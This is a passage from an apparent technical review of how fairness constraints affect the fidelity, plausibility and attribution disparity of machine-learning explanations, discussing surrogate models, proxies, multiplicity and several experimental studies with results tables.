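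The identity matters most when a constraint has reduced the classifier's gap to zero. Any gap in the surrogate then comes entirely from its residuals, so an auditor who judged the bank by the surrogate would mistake approximation error for a gap in the bank's classifier.

Equal mean residuals do not imply equal fidelity, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that each group has 100 people and the surrogate matches every decision in group A. In group B, it approves 10 people whom the classifier refuses and refuses 10 whom the classifier approves. The mean residual is zero in both groups, but fidelity is 100% in group A and 80% in group B. Conversely, if the surrogate wrongly approves 5 people in group A and wrongly refuses 5 in group B, its fidelity is 95% in both groups, but its demographic parity gap differs from the classifier's by 10 points.

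This also happened with real data in the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, where LIME's fidelity on the income data differed by 20.6 points between men and women but its mean residual differed by only 0.8 points. These residuals concern predicted probabilities, so they show that LIME preserved the difference in average probability, but not necessarily in approval rates. An auditor could have learned the network's average treatment of men and women quite accurately from explanations that were much less faithful for one sex.

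### Weight on proxies

Many lenders and employers are allowed to use group membership during training but not as an input to the finished classifier. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) use simulated hiring data to show how a fairness constraint can act under this restriction. Past hiring decisions in the data depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also had longer hair.

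A constrained classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with over 12 years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience. The constraint therefore reordered people within each group, hurting women who resembled men on the other features and helping men who resembled women.

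Lipton and colleagues did not study explanations, but their classifier is linear, so its attributions would have perfect fidelity for both groups and would include hair length. Including hair length would make the explanations less plausible, since few recruiters would mark it as relevant.

The same happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. The constraint nevertheless changed the decisions for 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose features were more typical of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) reports that the classifier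 used subfield as one of its proxies, favouring those that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. An applicant's explanation would then cite her subfield, which is a more plausible reason than hair length and so harder to recognise as a proxy.

Lipton and colleagues prove part of this account. They show that the most accurate way to reach given approval rates is to rank people within each group by their probability of success and use a separate cut-off for each group. A classifier without access to group membership can at best match that accuracy. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they never are in practice.

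Lipton and colleagues also show that if the other features determine the group exactly, a sufficiently flexible classifier can reconstruct it and apply any group-specific rule. Its explanations would contain no entry for group membership, because the group's influence would be spread over the features that reveal it. When the features reveal the group only partly, as they usually do, Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the reordering by example but do not prove that every constraint causes it.

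### A boundary that simple surrogates cannot follow

A flexible model can also satisfy a constraint by bending its decision boundary. Suppose an unconstrained network approves everyone who earns at least 40, which is 56 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The constrained network also approves applicants aged 25 to 30 who earn between 30 and 40. This adds 4 people in group A and 20 in group B, so each group now has 60 approvals.

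A surrogate with a single straight boundary cannot represent this exception. If it keeps the old rule of 40, its fidelity falls from 100% to 96% in group A and to 80% in group B. Closing the classifier's demographic parity gap has therefore created a fidelity gap of 16 points. The surrogate also still approves 56% of group A and 40% of group B, so it shows the parity gap that the constraint removed from the classifier.

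A fairness constraint may damage explanations more where there are few training cases. Bending the boundary there reduces accuracy only slightly, and LIME's altered copies may land where the network had almost no training data. If so, explanations should be worse for small groups and when they come from surrogates such as LIME and shallow trees. The total of SHAP's attributions should not be affected, because they always add up to the output.

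This mechanism is a conjecture. Popoola and Sheppard's survey lists a mismatch between explanation and model as one of three sources of unfair explanations. The audit by Dai and colleagues and the simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues also linked nonlinear models to gaps in explanation quality, but none of those models had a fairness constraint. A strong constraint might instead simplify the boundary, which would make it easier to approximate with a surrogate.

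Balagopalan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by varying how far LIME's altered copies lie from the original case. Fidelity gaps were small when the copies were very close, as expected if a curved boundary looks straight from nearby. They were also small when the copies were very far away, but because LIME gives distant copies so little weight that the surrogate mostly reproduces the output for the original case. A comparison between constrained and unconstrained models should therefore use several distances, because a gap at any one distance could reflect LIME's settings.

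### Separate cut-offs

Using a separate cut-off for each group doesn't change the scores or their attributions, so it cannot change how well the attributions describe the score for either group.

Fidelity to the decisions can still change. Suppose a surrogate gives Ana 34 points and the classifier gives her 36. With a cut-off of 40, both refuse her. If the bank lowers the cut-off for her group to 35, the classifier approves her and the surrogate does not. The surrogate's error is still two points, but it now leads to a different decision. How much fidelity each group loses depends on how many of its members score near the new cut-off.

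The attributions also omit the lower cut-off for Ana's group, which got her the loan. The bank could make the same decisions by keeping the cut-off at 40 and adding 5 points to the score of everyone in her group. Her explanation would then have an entry for group membership.

This choice of wording can even change the cancellation ratio from 0 to 1. In the example with income and savings, a lower cut-off for group B leaves the sum of absolute differences at 3 and the ratio at 0. A bonus of 3 points for group B produces the same decisions, but the group differences become 2, 1 and −3, so their absolute values sum to 6 and the ratio is 1. A measure of attribution disparity can therefore depend on how a developer writes down a policy as well as on the policy itself.

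Adjusting a classifier's finished predictions for fairness leaves every attribution of the score unchanged, but it can still bring explanations of error rates for different groups closer together. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides the credit for a classifier's true positive rate between men and women, and then between features. After an equalized odds adjustment to the predictions on census income data, men accounted for 51.7% of the total and women for 48.3%. The differences between the sexes in the features' contributions also shrank.

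Lipton and colleagues consider separate cut-offs for each group easier to understand than fairness constraints applied during training. Separate cut-offs preserve the ranking within each group, and the score still estimates a known quantity, such as the probability of repayment. A constraint applied during training distorts that estimate, so even a perfect attribution explains a number whose meaning is unclear.

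### Nearly constant predictions

A classifier that gives everyone the same decision satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, and one sentence explains it perfectly. Some constraints push classifiers towards this solution. When Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the demographic parity gap of their bar-exam network to about 1 point, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, applied an equalized odds constraint to a neural network that predicts urinary tract infections in young children. The share of infections the network detected fell from 53% to about 1%.

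When a classifier passes almost every student, a surrogate can have high fidelity for trivial reasons. The fidelity of the surrogate "everyone passes" in each group equals the classifier's predicted pass rate for that group, so its fidelity gap equals the classifier's demographic parity gap. If the classifier passes 99.5% of group A and 98.5% of group B, the gap is only 1 percentage point. Any constraint that closes the demographic parity gap also closes this surrogate's fidelity gap, even though the surrogate contains no information about individual students.

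Under this mechanism, fidelity should appear to improve for every group, and most for the group where it was lowest. However, the surrogate is wrong about every student the classifier predicts will fail, and these students are the most likely to want an explanation. AUROC would reveal the problem. The arithmetic is certain, but how often constraints have this effect is an empirical question. An experiment that reports better fidelity after a constraint should also report how many people still get each decision.

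### More models that disagree about individuals

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that a fairness constraint can increase predictive multiplicity, in which models with similar accuracy disagree about individuals. Their example has one feature and one cut-off. Without a constraint, the only best cut-off is 0, where the differences between groups in true and false positive rates average 0.15. Limiting this average to 0.1 rules out that cut-off and leaves two others, which are as accurate and as fair as each other. A loan applicant who falls between them is approved by one classifier and rejected by the other. Even if each decision is explained exactly, the two explanations will contradict each other.

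They also prove that equal accuracy across groups does not limit how much models disagree with each other. If each group is divided into ten equal parts and each of ten models is wrong only about a different part, every model is 90% accurate in every group, yet every person gets a wrong decision from exactly one model. The proof allows models of any form, so it shows that such sets of models exist, but not that training would find them. It also does not show that constraints increase disagreement, since unconstrained models could differ in the same way.

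Their evidence for an increase comes from experiments in which they trained ten models that differed only in their random seed and applied several fairness methods to each. On Brazilian college entrance data, the average difference in error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, including the algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, scores became more consistent across seeds for about half of the students but much less consistent for the other half. In another task, predicting student performance, the constrained predictions for 20% of students were comparable to a coin flip.

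The increase in variation can be avoided. With a third method, the models agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students. Averaging 30 constrained models reduced the variation in scores to the level of unconstrained models, and the averaged models remained fair. Models with loose and strict constraints varied about equally, and both varied more than unconstrained models.

Long and colleagues did not measure explanations, but Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) connect unstable decisions to them. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, they argue that people whose decisions are unstable may not receive reliable explanations or reliable advice on changing the outcome. They derive the probability that a person's decision flips among equally accurate models. This probability depends on how certain the person's outcome is, so a group with more borderline cases would have less reliable explanations. But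 their analysis treats two models as identical if they make the same decisions, so it does not cover models that make the same decisions for different reasons.

This form of instability appears only when someone retrains the model. Measures of fidelity, or of stability under small changes to the input, are computed on one model at a time and can miss it completely. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work in which Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness measures also varied substantially between training runs.

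### Removing group information from the data

There is also an argument that some constraints should make explanations more equal. Suppose the features X contain no information about the group G, so X and G are independent. The classifier's decision B(X) depends only on X, as does the surrogate's decision E(X). Whether the two agree therefore also depends only on X, and must be independent of the group:

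P(E(X) = B(X) | group A) = P(E(X) = B(X) | group B)

If the features X are independent of group membership G, the fidelity gap between groups is zero for every classifier and surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues present the argument for people with a positive true outcome. If X and G are independent among these people, fidelity for them is equal across groups.

The argument is valid, but its assumption is much stronger than decision fairness. Demographic parity requires only the decision, not the features, to be independent of the group. The network with an exception for ages 25 to 30 approves 60% of each group, but its surrogate still has a fidelity gap of 16 points. The argument therefore supports constraints that remove group information from the data, but not those that only equalise decisions.

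Cleaning each feature separately may not be enough either. Suppose two features are coin flips, and people belong to group A if the flips match and to group B if they don't. Neither feature alone reveals anything about the group, but together they determine it. The surrogate must also use the cleaned features, because if the classifier uses them and the surrogate uses the original income and debt, the surrogate's errors can still depend on the group.

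Balagopalan and colleagues tested the idea on their intensive-care data by keeping only ten features that individually had no measurable relationship with the patient's sex. Together, those features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 of guessing. The global surrogates' agreement with the classifiers differed between men and women by at most 0.6 points, compared with up to 2.2 points with all features. However, the AUROC gap for a decision tree was still as high as 6.6 points, and the classifiers predicted death for only about 3% of patients.

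On the bar-exam data, the same procedure left so little information that every model predicted a single outcome for all students. The fidelity gaps were therefore zero, but the explanations were trivial. When the researchers repeated the failing students' records in the training data, the neural network predicted both outcomes again, and its fidelity gaps were at most 0.8 points. But it was a poor classifier, with an AUROC of only 0.62 for the true outcome. The intensive-care result is more informative because the gaps in agreement also shrank when the researchers balanced the outcomes in training, which suggests that nearly constant predictions were not the only reason they shrank.

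## Experiments on explanation quality before and after a fairness constraint

Few researchers have compared the quality of a classifier's explanations with and without a fairness constraint, which is the most direct test of the constraint's effect. Balagopalan and colleagues made this comparison on tabular data, as did Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) in *Fairness and Explainability*. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) and *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* use text.

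| Study | Constraint | Measure of explanation quality | Quality by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Adversarial training; balanced group sizes; removal of features | Fidelity of surrogates | Yes, as a gap |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two existing methods and a new one | Effect of masking the top feature | Yes, as a gap among the best-explained people |
| Brandl and colleagues | Five bias-mitigation methods | Sufficiency of the top words; agreement with marked passages | No, averages only |
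| *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* | Adversarial training | Plausibility | Yes, for eight groups |

### Adversarial training on bar-exam and intensive-care data

Balagopalan and colleagues retrained two of the neural networks from their audit, one that predicts who passes the bar exam and one that predicts who dies in intensive care. They used the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues and aimed for a demographic parity gap of about 1 point.

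On the intensive-care data, the parity gap fell from 2.0 to 0.6 points. On the bar-exam data, it fell only from 14 to 9 points. Another network trained on the bar-exam data had a gap of about 1 point but predicted that nearly every student would pass. The bar-exam results below are for the network with the 9-point gap.

The researchers fitted an additive model and a shallow decision tree to each constrained network. The table shows the mean fidelity gap between groups in percentage points, measured first by agreement on decisions and then by AUROC.

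| Data and surrogate | Agreement: unconstrained | Agreement: constrained | AUROC: unconstrained | AUROC: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, additive model | 7.3 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Bar exam, tree | 7.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Intensive care, additive model | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Intensive care, tree | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The gap in agreement narrowed in all four cases. The AUROC gap narrowed for the additive model but widened for the tree. A tree can match most of the decisions in every group and still rank people much better in one group than in another.

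The bar-exam rows compare networks trained on different data, because the researchers repeated the failing students' records when they trained the unconstrained network but not the constrained one. They also explained an unconstrained network trained without the repetition, which makes a better comparison. For that network, the gaps in agreement were 3.0 points for the additive model and 3.9 for the tree, and the AUROC gaps were 4.9 and 21.7 points. All four gaps were smaller under the constraint. The tree's AUROC gap fell from 21.7 to 7.0 points, whereas it rose in the original comparison. The tree's gap in agreement fell by only 3.1 points, compared with 6.6 in the original comparison.

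The figure of 21.7 is fragile. Without the repetition, networks tended to predict failure for less than 1% of students, or at most about 20 of the roughly 2,040 in the test data. With so few predicted failures across five racial groups, one or two students could change a group's AUROC considerably. Balagopalan and colleagues also do not give this network's parity gap, so the bar-exam comparison does not show how much fairer the decisions became.

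The constrained bar-exam network was also a poor classifier. Its AUROC for the true outcome was 0.62, compared with 0.83 for the unconstrained network in the table. Its accuracy was 92%, whereas predicting that every student passes would give 95%. Only 5% of students fail, so the network must have wrongly predicted failure for at least 3% of students.

The intensive-care comparison is cleaner, but the network was already nearly fair, so the constraint had little to change. The tree's AUROC gap rose by 1.1 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.5 points over five runs of the unconstrained network. The additive model's gap in agreement fell from 2.2 to 1.0 points, a change of twice that gap's standard deviation. Balagopalan and colleagues give no standard deviations for the constrained networks.

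Significance tests are of limited use with only a few runs, so *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports the difference for each of its five random seeds. With five pairs of results, the smallest possible p-value of a two-sided signed-rank test is 2/32, or 0.0625, so even five differences in the same direction would not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

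Retraining may also have changed more than fairness. The constrained intensive-care network predicted deaths slightly better than the unconstrained one (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.78). Balagopalan and colleagues used different software libraries for the unconstrained and constrained networks. Training a network in the second library with the adversary switched off would have separated the effect of the constraint from that of the software. They also report only global surrogates for the constrained networks, although LIME had the largest gaps in their audit.

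### Balanced groups and fewer features

Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the group sizes in the training data of all four datasets. This test is broader than the adversarial one, but the constraint is milder. For the neural networks, the mean gap in agreement widened in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset and explanation method and narrowed in the other 5.

| Neural network | LIME: before and after | Additive model: before and after | Tree: before and after |
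|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20.6 → 19.1 | 2.4 → 3.6 | 3.4 → 5.0 |
| Bar exam | 12.2 → 6.7 | 7.3 → 8.5 | 7.4 → 9.1 |
| Death in intensive care | 1.4 → 2.2 | 2.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| Reoffending | 2.4 → 4.6 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 1.7 |

Many of these changes are within the variation between runs. The bar-exam network changed most. LIME's gap in agreement on decisions nearly halved, which on its own would suggest that balancing the groups had helped. But LIME's AUROC gap grew from 6.6 to 8.6 points, and the tree's grew from 5.8 to 10.8. Average fidelity by AUROC also fell, from 93.5% to 88.9% for LIME and from 91.1% to 85.2% for the tree.

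The third intervention was to remove features that reveal the group. In all four datasets, the original features predicted group membership significantly better than chance. On the intensive-care data, keeping only 10 of the 49 features reduced the network's gap in agreement more than either of the other interventions did:

| Intensive-care network | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.2 | 2.0 |
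| Balanced groups | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial training | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Ten features | 0.5 | 0.6 |

This order fits the argument for removing group information from the features themselves. But the network with ten features also predicted death less often, for about 3% of patients instead of 8%, which makes it easier for any surrogate to agree with the network. Smaller gaps did not always mean better explanations. For the logistic regression, the gap in the tree's agreement fell from 1.2 to 0.1 points, but the tree's overall fidelity by AUROC also fell, from 84.6% to 77.2%.

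### Masking the most important feature

Zhao and colleagues measured explanation quality by masking the feature that an explanation ranks highest. The explanation scores 1 if a correct prediction becomes wrong, because the feature evidently mattered. It scores 0 if nothing changes and −1 if a wrong prediction becomes correct. The explanations came from GraphLIME, a relative of LIME that uses a person's closest neighbours in the data.

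They then took the K percent of people with the highest scores and defined two gaps:

ratio-based gap = | share of group A in the top K percent − share of group B in the top K percent |

value-based gap = | mean score of group A's members in the top K percent − mean score of group B's |

Suppose each group has 100 people and K is 50. If 60 people from group A and 40 from group B are in the top half, the ratio-based gap is 20 points. If there are 50 from each group, the ratio-based gap is zero, but a value-based gap remains if group A's 50 have a higher mean score.

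Neither gap measures how bad the explanations are for everyone else. Group B's other 50 members could have much worse explanations than group A's without affecting either number. The score also depends on the classifier's accuracy, because only people with a correct prediction can score 1. If the classifier is right about 80% of group A and 60% of group B, at most 60% of group B can score 1, however good the explanations are. A constraint that equalises accuracy could therefore narrow these gaps without improving any explanation.

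Zhao and colleagues compared their Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (CFA) with an ordinary neural network and two existing methods for demographic parity, which were Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm and a method that reweights the training cases. The data covered 1,000 German borrowers, 18,876 defendants who might reoffend on bail, and the marks of 649 students in Portuguese and mathematics. Defendants were grouped by race, and borrowers and students by gender. All gaps are in percentage points.

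| Data and gap | Ordinary network | Agarwal and colleagues | Reweighting | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit: demographic parity | 39.8 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
| German credit: ratio-based | 4.5 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| German credit: value-based | 8.9 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| Reoffending: demographic parity | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Reoffending: ratio-based | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending: value-based | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
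| Portuguese: demographic parity | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese: ratio-based | 8.7 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Portuguese: value-based | 4.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Mathematics: demographic parity | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics: ratio-based | 9.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Mathematics: value-based | 4.2 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

On the German data, every fair method had larger explanation gaps than the ordinary network. On the other three datasets, the ratio-based gap narrowed or stayed level with every method, while the value-based gap widened in some cases and narrowed in others. The German data matter most because only they had a large parity gap to remove. But the results on them are noisy, since the ordinary network's value-based gap of 8.9 points had a standard deviation of 9.0 over five runs.

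Zhao and colleagues applied the two existing methods to logistic regressions, so some of the difference in the explanations may come from the simpler model. CFA is a better comparison with the ordinary network because it adds a penalty to the same kind of neural network.

CFA works in rounds. The network first processes everyone's features into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which its last part makes the prediction. GraphLIME finds the most important feature for each person, and the network processes the data again with that feature masked. The penalty then measures how far apart the two groups' representations are, both before and after masking, among people with the same true outcome:

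total loss = prediction error + λ × (distance before masking + distance after masking)

If the two groups have similar representations in both cases, masking should affect their predictions similarly, and explanation quality should be about equal. The first distance also serves as an ordinary penalty for unfair decisions, so a single penalty addresses both unfair decisions and unequal explanation quality. To measure the distance, Zhao and colleagues projected the representations onto random lines, sorted the people in each group along each line, and compared their positions.

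Compared with the ordinary network, CFA narrowed the demographic parity gap and the ratio-based explanation gap on three datasets each. It narrowed the value-based explanation gap on only one, by 0.2 points. On the German data, CFA reduced the parity gap by more than 32 points, but both explanation gaps grew. Zhao and colleagues attribute such results partly to the number of competing aims and to how they chose the settings.

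The settings were chosen by an overall score, which is the average of three accuracy measures minus the average gaps in decisions and in explanations. CFA had the best overall score on all four datasets. On the German data, the score rose from 24.8 to 53.3 even though the average explanation gap grew from 6.7 to 11.4 points, because better scores for decisions and accuracy outweighed the larger gap. CFA's accuracy there was 70%, the same as a classifier would get by calling every borrower a good risk. CFA may therefore have approached parity partly by giving most people the same decision.

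As λ increased, the explanation gaps narrowed steadily on the reoffending data but showed no clear trend elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also added only the first distance, without the masking step, to two fair classifiers for graphs (data about connected people), and the gaps in both decisions and explanations narrowed. An ordinary fairness penalty can therefore make explanations more equal by this measure, but not reliably, as the German results show.

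### Biographies and human-rights cases

Brandl and colleagues trained RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to read a short biography and identify which of five medical occupations the person has. In the training data, 91% of nurses were women and 85% of surgeons were men. The second was to predict which of five articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. These cases fell into two groups, those against Eastern European states and those against all other states.

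Two of the five methods change the data. One repeats examples from the rarer group within each class, such as male nurses, and the other replaces names and gendered words with neutral ones. A third method balances the groups and gives more weight during training to the group on which the model does worse. The remaining two are fairness constraints only in a loose sense, because they use no group information. They discourage overconfident predictions, on the theory that overconfidence comes from misleading shortcuts in the data.

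The researchers explained the models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the input words. They measured faithfulness by whether the highest-ranked words are enough for a prediction. They measured plausibility as the share of the passages marked as relevant that also ranked highest in the explanation. The table gives both measures averaged over everyone. The performance gap is the difference between groups in F1, a score that combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

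| Method | Biographies: performance gap | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Court cases: performance gap | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88.5 | 52.0 | 0.2 | 77.4 | 48.8 |
| Repeat the rarer group | 3.7 | 88.0 | 47.8 | 2.5 | 77.0 | 50.5 |
| Neutralise gendered words | 4.2 | 88.0 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| Weight the worse-served group | 2.2 | 88.4 | 48.8 | 3.0 | 77.9 | 49.8 |
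| Penalise large output scores | 1.0 | 88.5 | 49.4 | 2.9 | 78.8 | 49.9 |
| Penalise predictable successes | 1.9 | 87.3 | 45.5 | 0.5 | 78.2 | 49.2 |

Faithfulness changed by at most 1.4 points. With every method, plausibility fell on the biographies and rose slightly on the court cases. The fall is the larger change, but it was measured on only 100 biographies with human annotations, and the scores varied by about 1 to 3 points between training runs. For the court cases, an automatic procedure selected the relevant paragraphs, not human annotators.

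Brandl and colleagues call fairness and explainability independent because improving one did not improve the other. They also tested whether improving explainability makes a model fairer, using three methods that make the model select a short passage and base its prediction on that passage alone. On the court cases, all three methods raised plausibility, to between 50.9 and 57.1, but also widened the performance gap. On the biographies, they lowered plausibility and widened the gap in two cases out of three.

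The evidence for independence is weak because the constraints mostly failed to make the models fairer. Only one method clearly narrowed the gender gap, and none narrowed the gap on the court cases, where it was already almost zero. Even these results are uncertain, because on the validation data, a separate set used to choose between training runs, the gender gap was 4.7 points without any method and smaller with each of the five. The experiment therefore gives more evidence about how bias-mitigation methods affect explanations than about how fairer decisions affect them.

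The faithfulness scores also don't directly measure whether an explanation reflects the original classifier. To compare all methods on the same basis, Brandl and colleagues gave the highest-ranked words to a separate, larger RoBERTa model. If that model can identify a nurse from the word "nursing", the explanation scores well even if the original classifier didn't rely on that word. A constraint could therefore make an explanation less faithful to the classifier it explains without lowering this score.

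The averages also don't show whether explanation quality became more equal between groups. If faithfulness rose by 4 points for men and fell by 4 for women in a balanced sample, the average would stay the same while the gap between the groups changed by 8 points. Brandl and colleagues report each group's performance but not the quality of its explanations.

In an additional experiment, the constraint had a large effect. The researchers removed all male nurses and psychologists from the training data, along with all female surgeons, dentists and physicians. The ordinary model identified no male nurses and got an F1 of only 15 for female surgeons. Neutralising gendered words raised the F1 scores for these two groups to 62 and 69. Before this change, the most important words for female nurses included "Mrs." and "she". Afterwards, they were mostly terms such as "nurse" and "nursing". These explanations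 look more sensible because the classifier is more sensible, but the researchers do not report faithfulness or plausibility for this experiment.

### Hate speech aimed at different groups

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* reports plausibility for each group. The data are social media posts that people labelled as normal, offensive or hateful, marking the words that justified the label. The groups are the eight communities that the posts are about, such as women, refugees and Jewish people, not the people who wrote them. The plausibility gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average group scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

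One version of RoBERTa was trained against an adversary that predicted the targeted group from the model's internal representation. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the plausibility gap from 0.058 to 0.036 with integrated gradients and from 0.049 to 0.028 with SHAP. Average plausibility rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.56 with integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.49 with SHAP, so worse explanations overall do not account for the smaller gap. In a related version that also learned from the marked words, each increase in the adversary's strength reduced the gap.

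This is the clearest improvement in any of the four studies, but it comes from a single random seed. The accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa also varies within the paper, from 69% in the main comparison to 75% in the comparison with the adversarial version, and this difference is larger than any effect of the adversary on accuracy. The SHAP scores were computed on only 1,400 examples. If that sample resembled the full data, the smallest groups would have contributed about 65 examples each.

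The paper shows that explanations can be more equally plausible across groups when an adversary is used to hide the group from the model's internal representation, but it does not measure whether the decisions also became fairer. Explanations can also be equally plausible across groups without being equally faithful to the model.

### Images and other measures

None of the four studies used images, and no published study appears to compare the fidelity of image explanations for each group before and after a fairness constraint. Özbulak and colleagues trained medical-image classifiers with fairness penalties, but they measured attribution disparity instead of explanation quality. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) compares attribution maps of retinal photographs between demographic groups and describes quantitative analyses of such differences as limited. Its consistency score measures how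 similar the maps are across groups, so maps that highlight the wrong part of the retina for everyone could score as well as accurate ones.

Recent work on tabular data does not fill the gap either. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures differences between groups in the stability of explanations, but uses the measure as a training target alongside decision fairness. Anderson and Visweswaran compare SHAP rankings for each racial group before and after a constraint. This can show that the model now relies on different features, but not whether SHAP describes the model better or worse.

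## Experiments on whether constrained models weigh features alike for each group

Experiments on attribution disparity measure which features a model relies on for each group. They do not measure how accurately explanations describe the model, and their results conflict. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) finds that fairness constraints leave attribution disparity unchanged or increase it, while *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* (Yang and Howe, 2024) finds that fairness penalties tend to reduce it.

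### Matched applicants and a shared baseline

Popoola and Sheppard call their measure counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC), although a higher score means less consistency. They first match each person with someone from the other group who has the same true outcome and the most similar financial features, such as income or debt. The match is a real person from the training data. Next, they compute integrated gradients for both people from one shared baseline, which is the average member of the first person's group among those with the same outcome. Finally, they scale both lists of attributions to length 1 and halve the distance between them:

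CEC = ½ × ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖ = sin(θ/2),

where a and b are the two lists and θ is the angle between them. The score is 0 if the features count in the same proportions for both people, about 0.71 if the lists are at right angles, and 1 if they are exactly opposed. A model's score is the average over everyone.

Under the bank's formula, Ana's attributions are −5 for income, −10 for debt and +6 for years in the job. Suppose her match, Ben, earns 44, owes 28 and has been in his job for 7 years. His attributions, measured from the same average applicant, are −3, −8 and +4. After scaling, the lists are (−0.39, −0.79, 0.47) and (−0.32, −0.85, 0.42), which gives a score of 0.05. The formula is the same for both, so the score reflects only the differences between Ana and Ben.

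The shared baseline avoids the distortion that comes from comparing each person with their own group's average. In an example by Popoola and Sheppard, that comparison gives an income of 62 a smaller attribution than an income of 60, because the first person's group earns more on average. They also prove that, for a model with nearly constant slopes, the baseline cancels out of the difference between the two attributions:

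aₖ − bₖ ≈ (difference between the two people in feature k) × slope

They present this as a way to isolate discrimination, but the formula assumes the same slope for both people, so any remaining difference is between the people themselves. The baseline also matters again once the lists are scaled to length 1. Suppose one applicant earns 52 and is otherwise average, and the match owes 21 and is otherwise average. Their scaled attributions are (+1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so their score is 0.71, even though they are nearly identical and the bank uses the same formula for both. If both were far from the average in the same direction, the same small differences would hardly affect the score.

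Popoola and Sheppard sort people into four regimes, depending on whether the two matched people get the same decision and have similar attributions:

| | Similar attributions | Different attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Regime A | Regime B |
| Different decisions | Regime C | Regime D |

They are most concerned about Regime B because measures of decision fairness cannot detect it. They call it hidden bias and compare it to a lender who judges men mainly by credit score and women mainly by employment history.

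### Five constraints on four datasets

The researchers trained an unconstrained neural network and applied five fairness constraints, all aimed at equalized odds. These were the repaired features of Feldman and colleagues, the separate cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues, the algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, adversarial training, and a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for unequal error rates during training according to how large the gap still is. They also trained a network with their own loss, which adds penalties for the equalized odds gap and the squared CEC scores to the prediction error.

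The data covered German borrowers and American incomes, both grouped by gender, and American mortgage applications from 2024, grouped by race. A synthetic dataset had 10,000 people whose outcomes depended only on financial features. The table shows the average CEC scores.

| Model | German credit | Income | Synthetic | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.559 | 0.478 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
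| Repaired features | 0.536 | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.389 |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.547 | 0.602 | 0.601 | 0.398 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.544 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.394 |
| Lagrangian | 0.561 | 0.479 | 0.293 | 0.362 |
| Adversarial | 0.556 | 0.485 | 0.292 | 0.359 |
| CEC loss | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.275 | 0.159 |

On the income data, disparity rose from 0.478 to about 0.60 under three constraints and hardly changed under the other two. The same three constraints more than doubled disparity on the synthetic data. On the German data, disparity stayed near 0.55 under all five constraints.

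Training with the CEC loss gave the lowest disparity on every dataset. On the income data, it also halved the equalized odds gap, from 0.124 to 0.062, while AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.876. Part of the reduction may come from the network relying less on features that differ between matched people, whether or not the unconstrained network had treated the groups differently.

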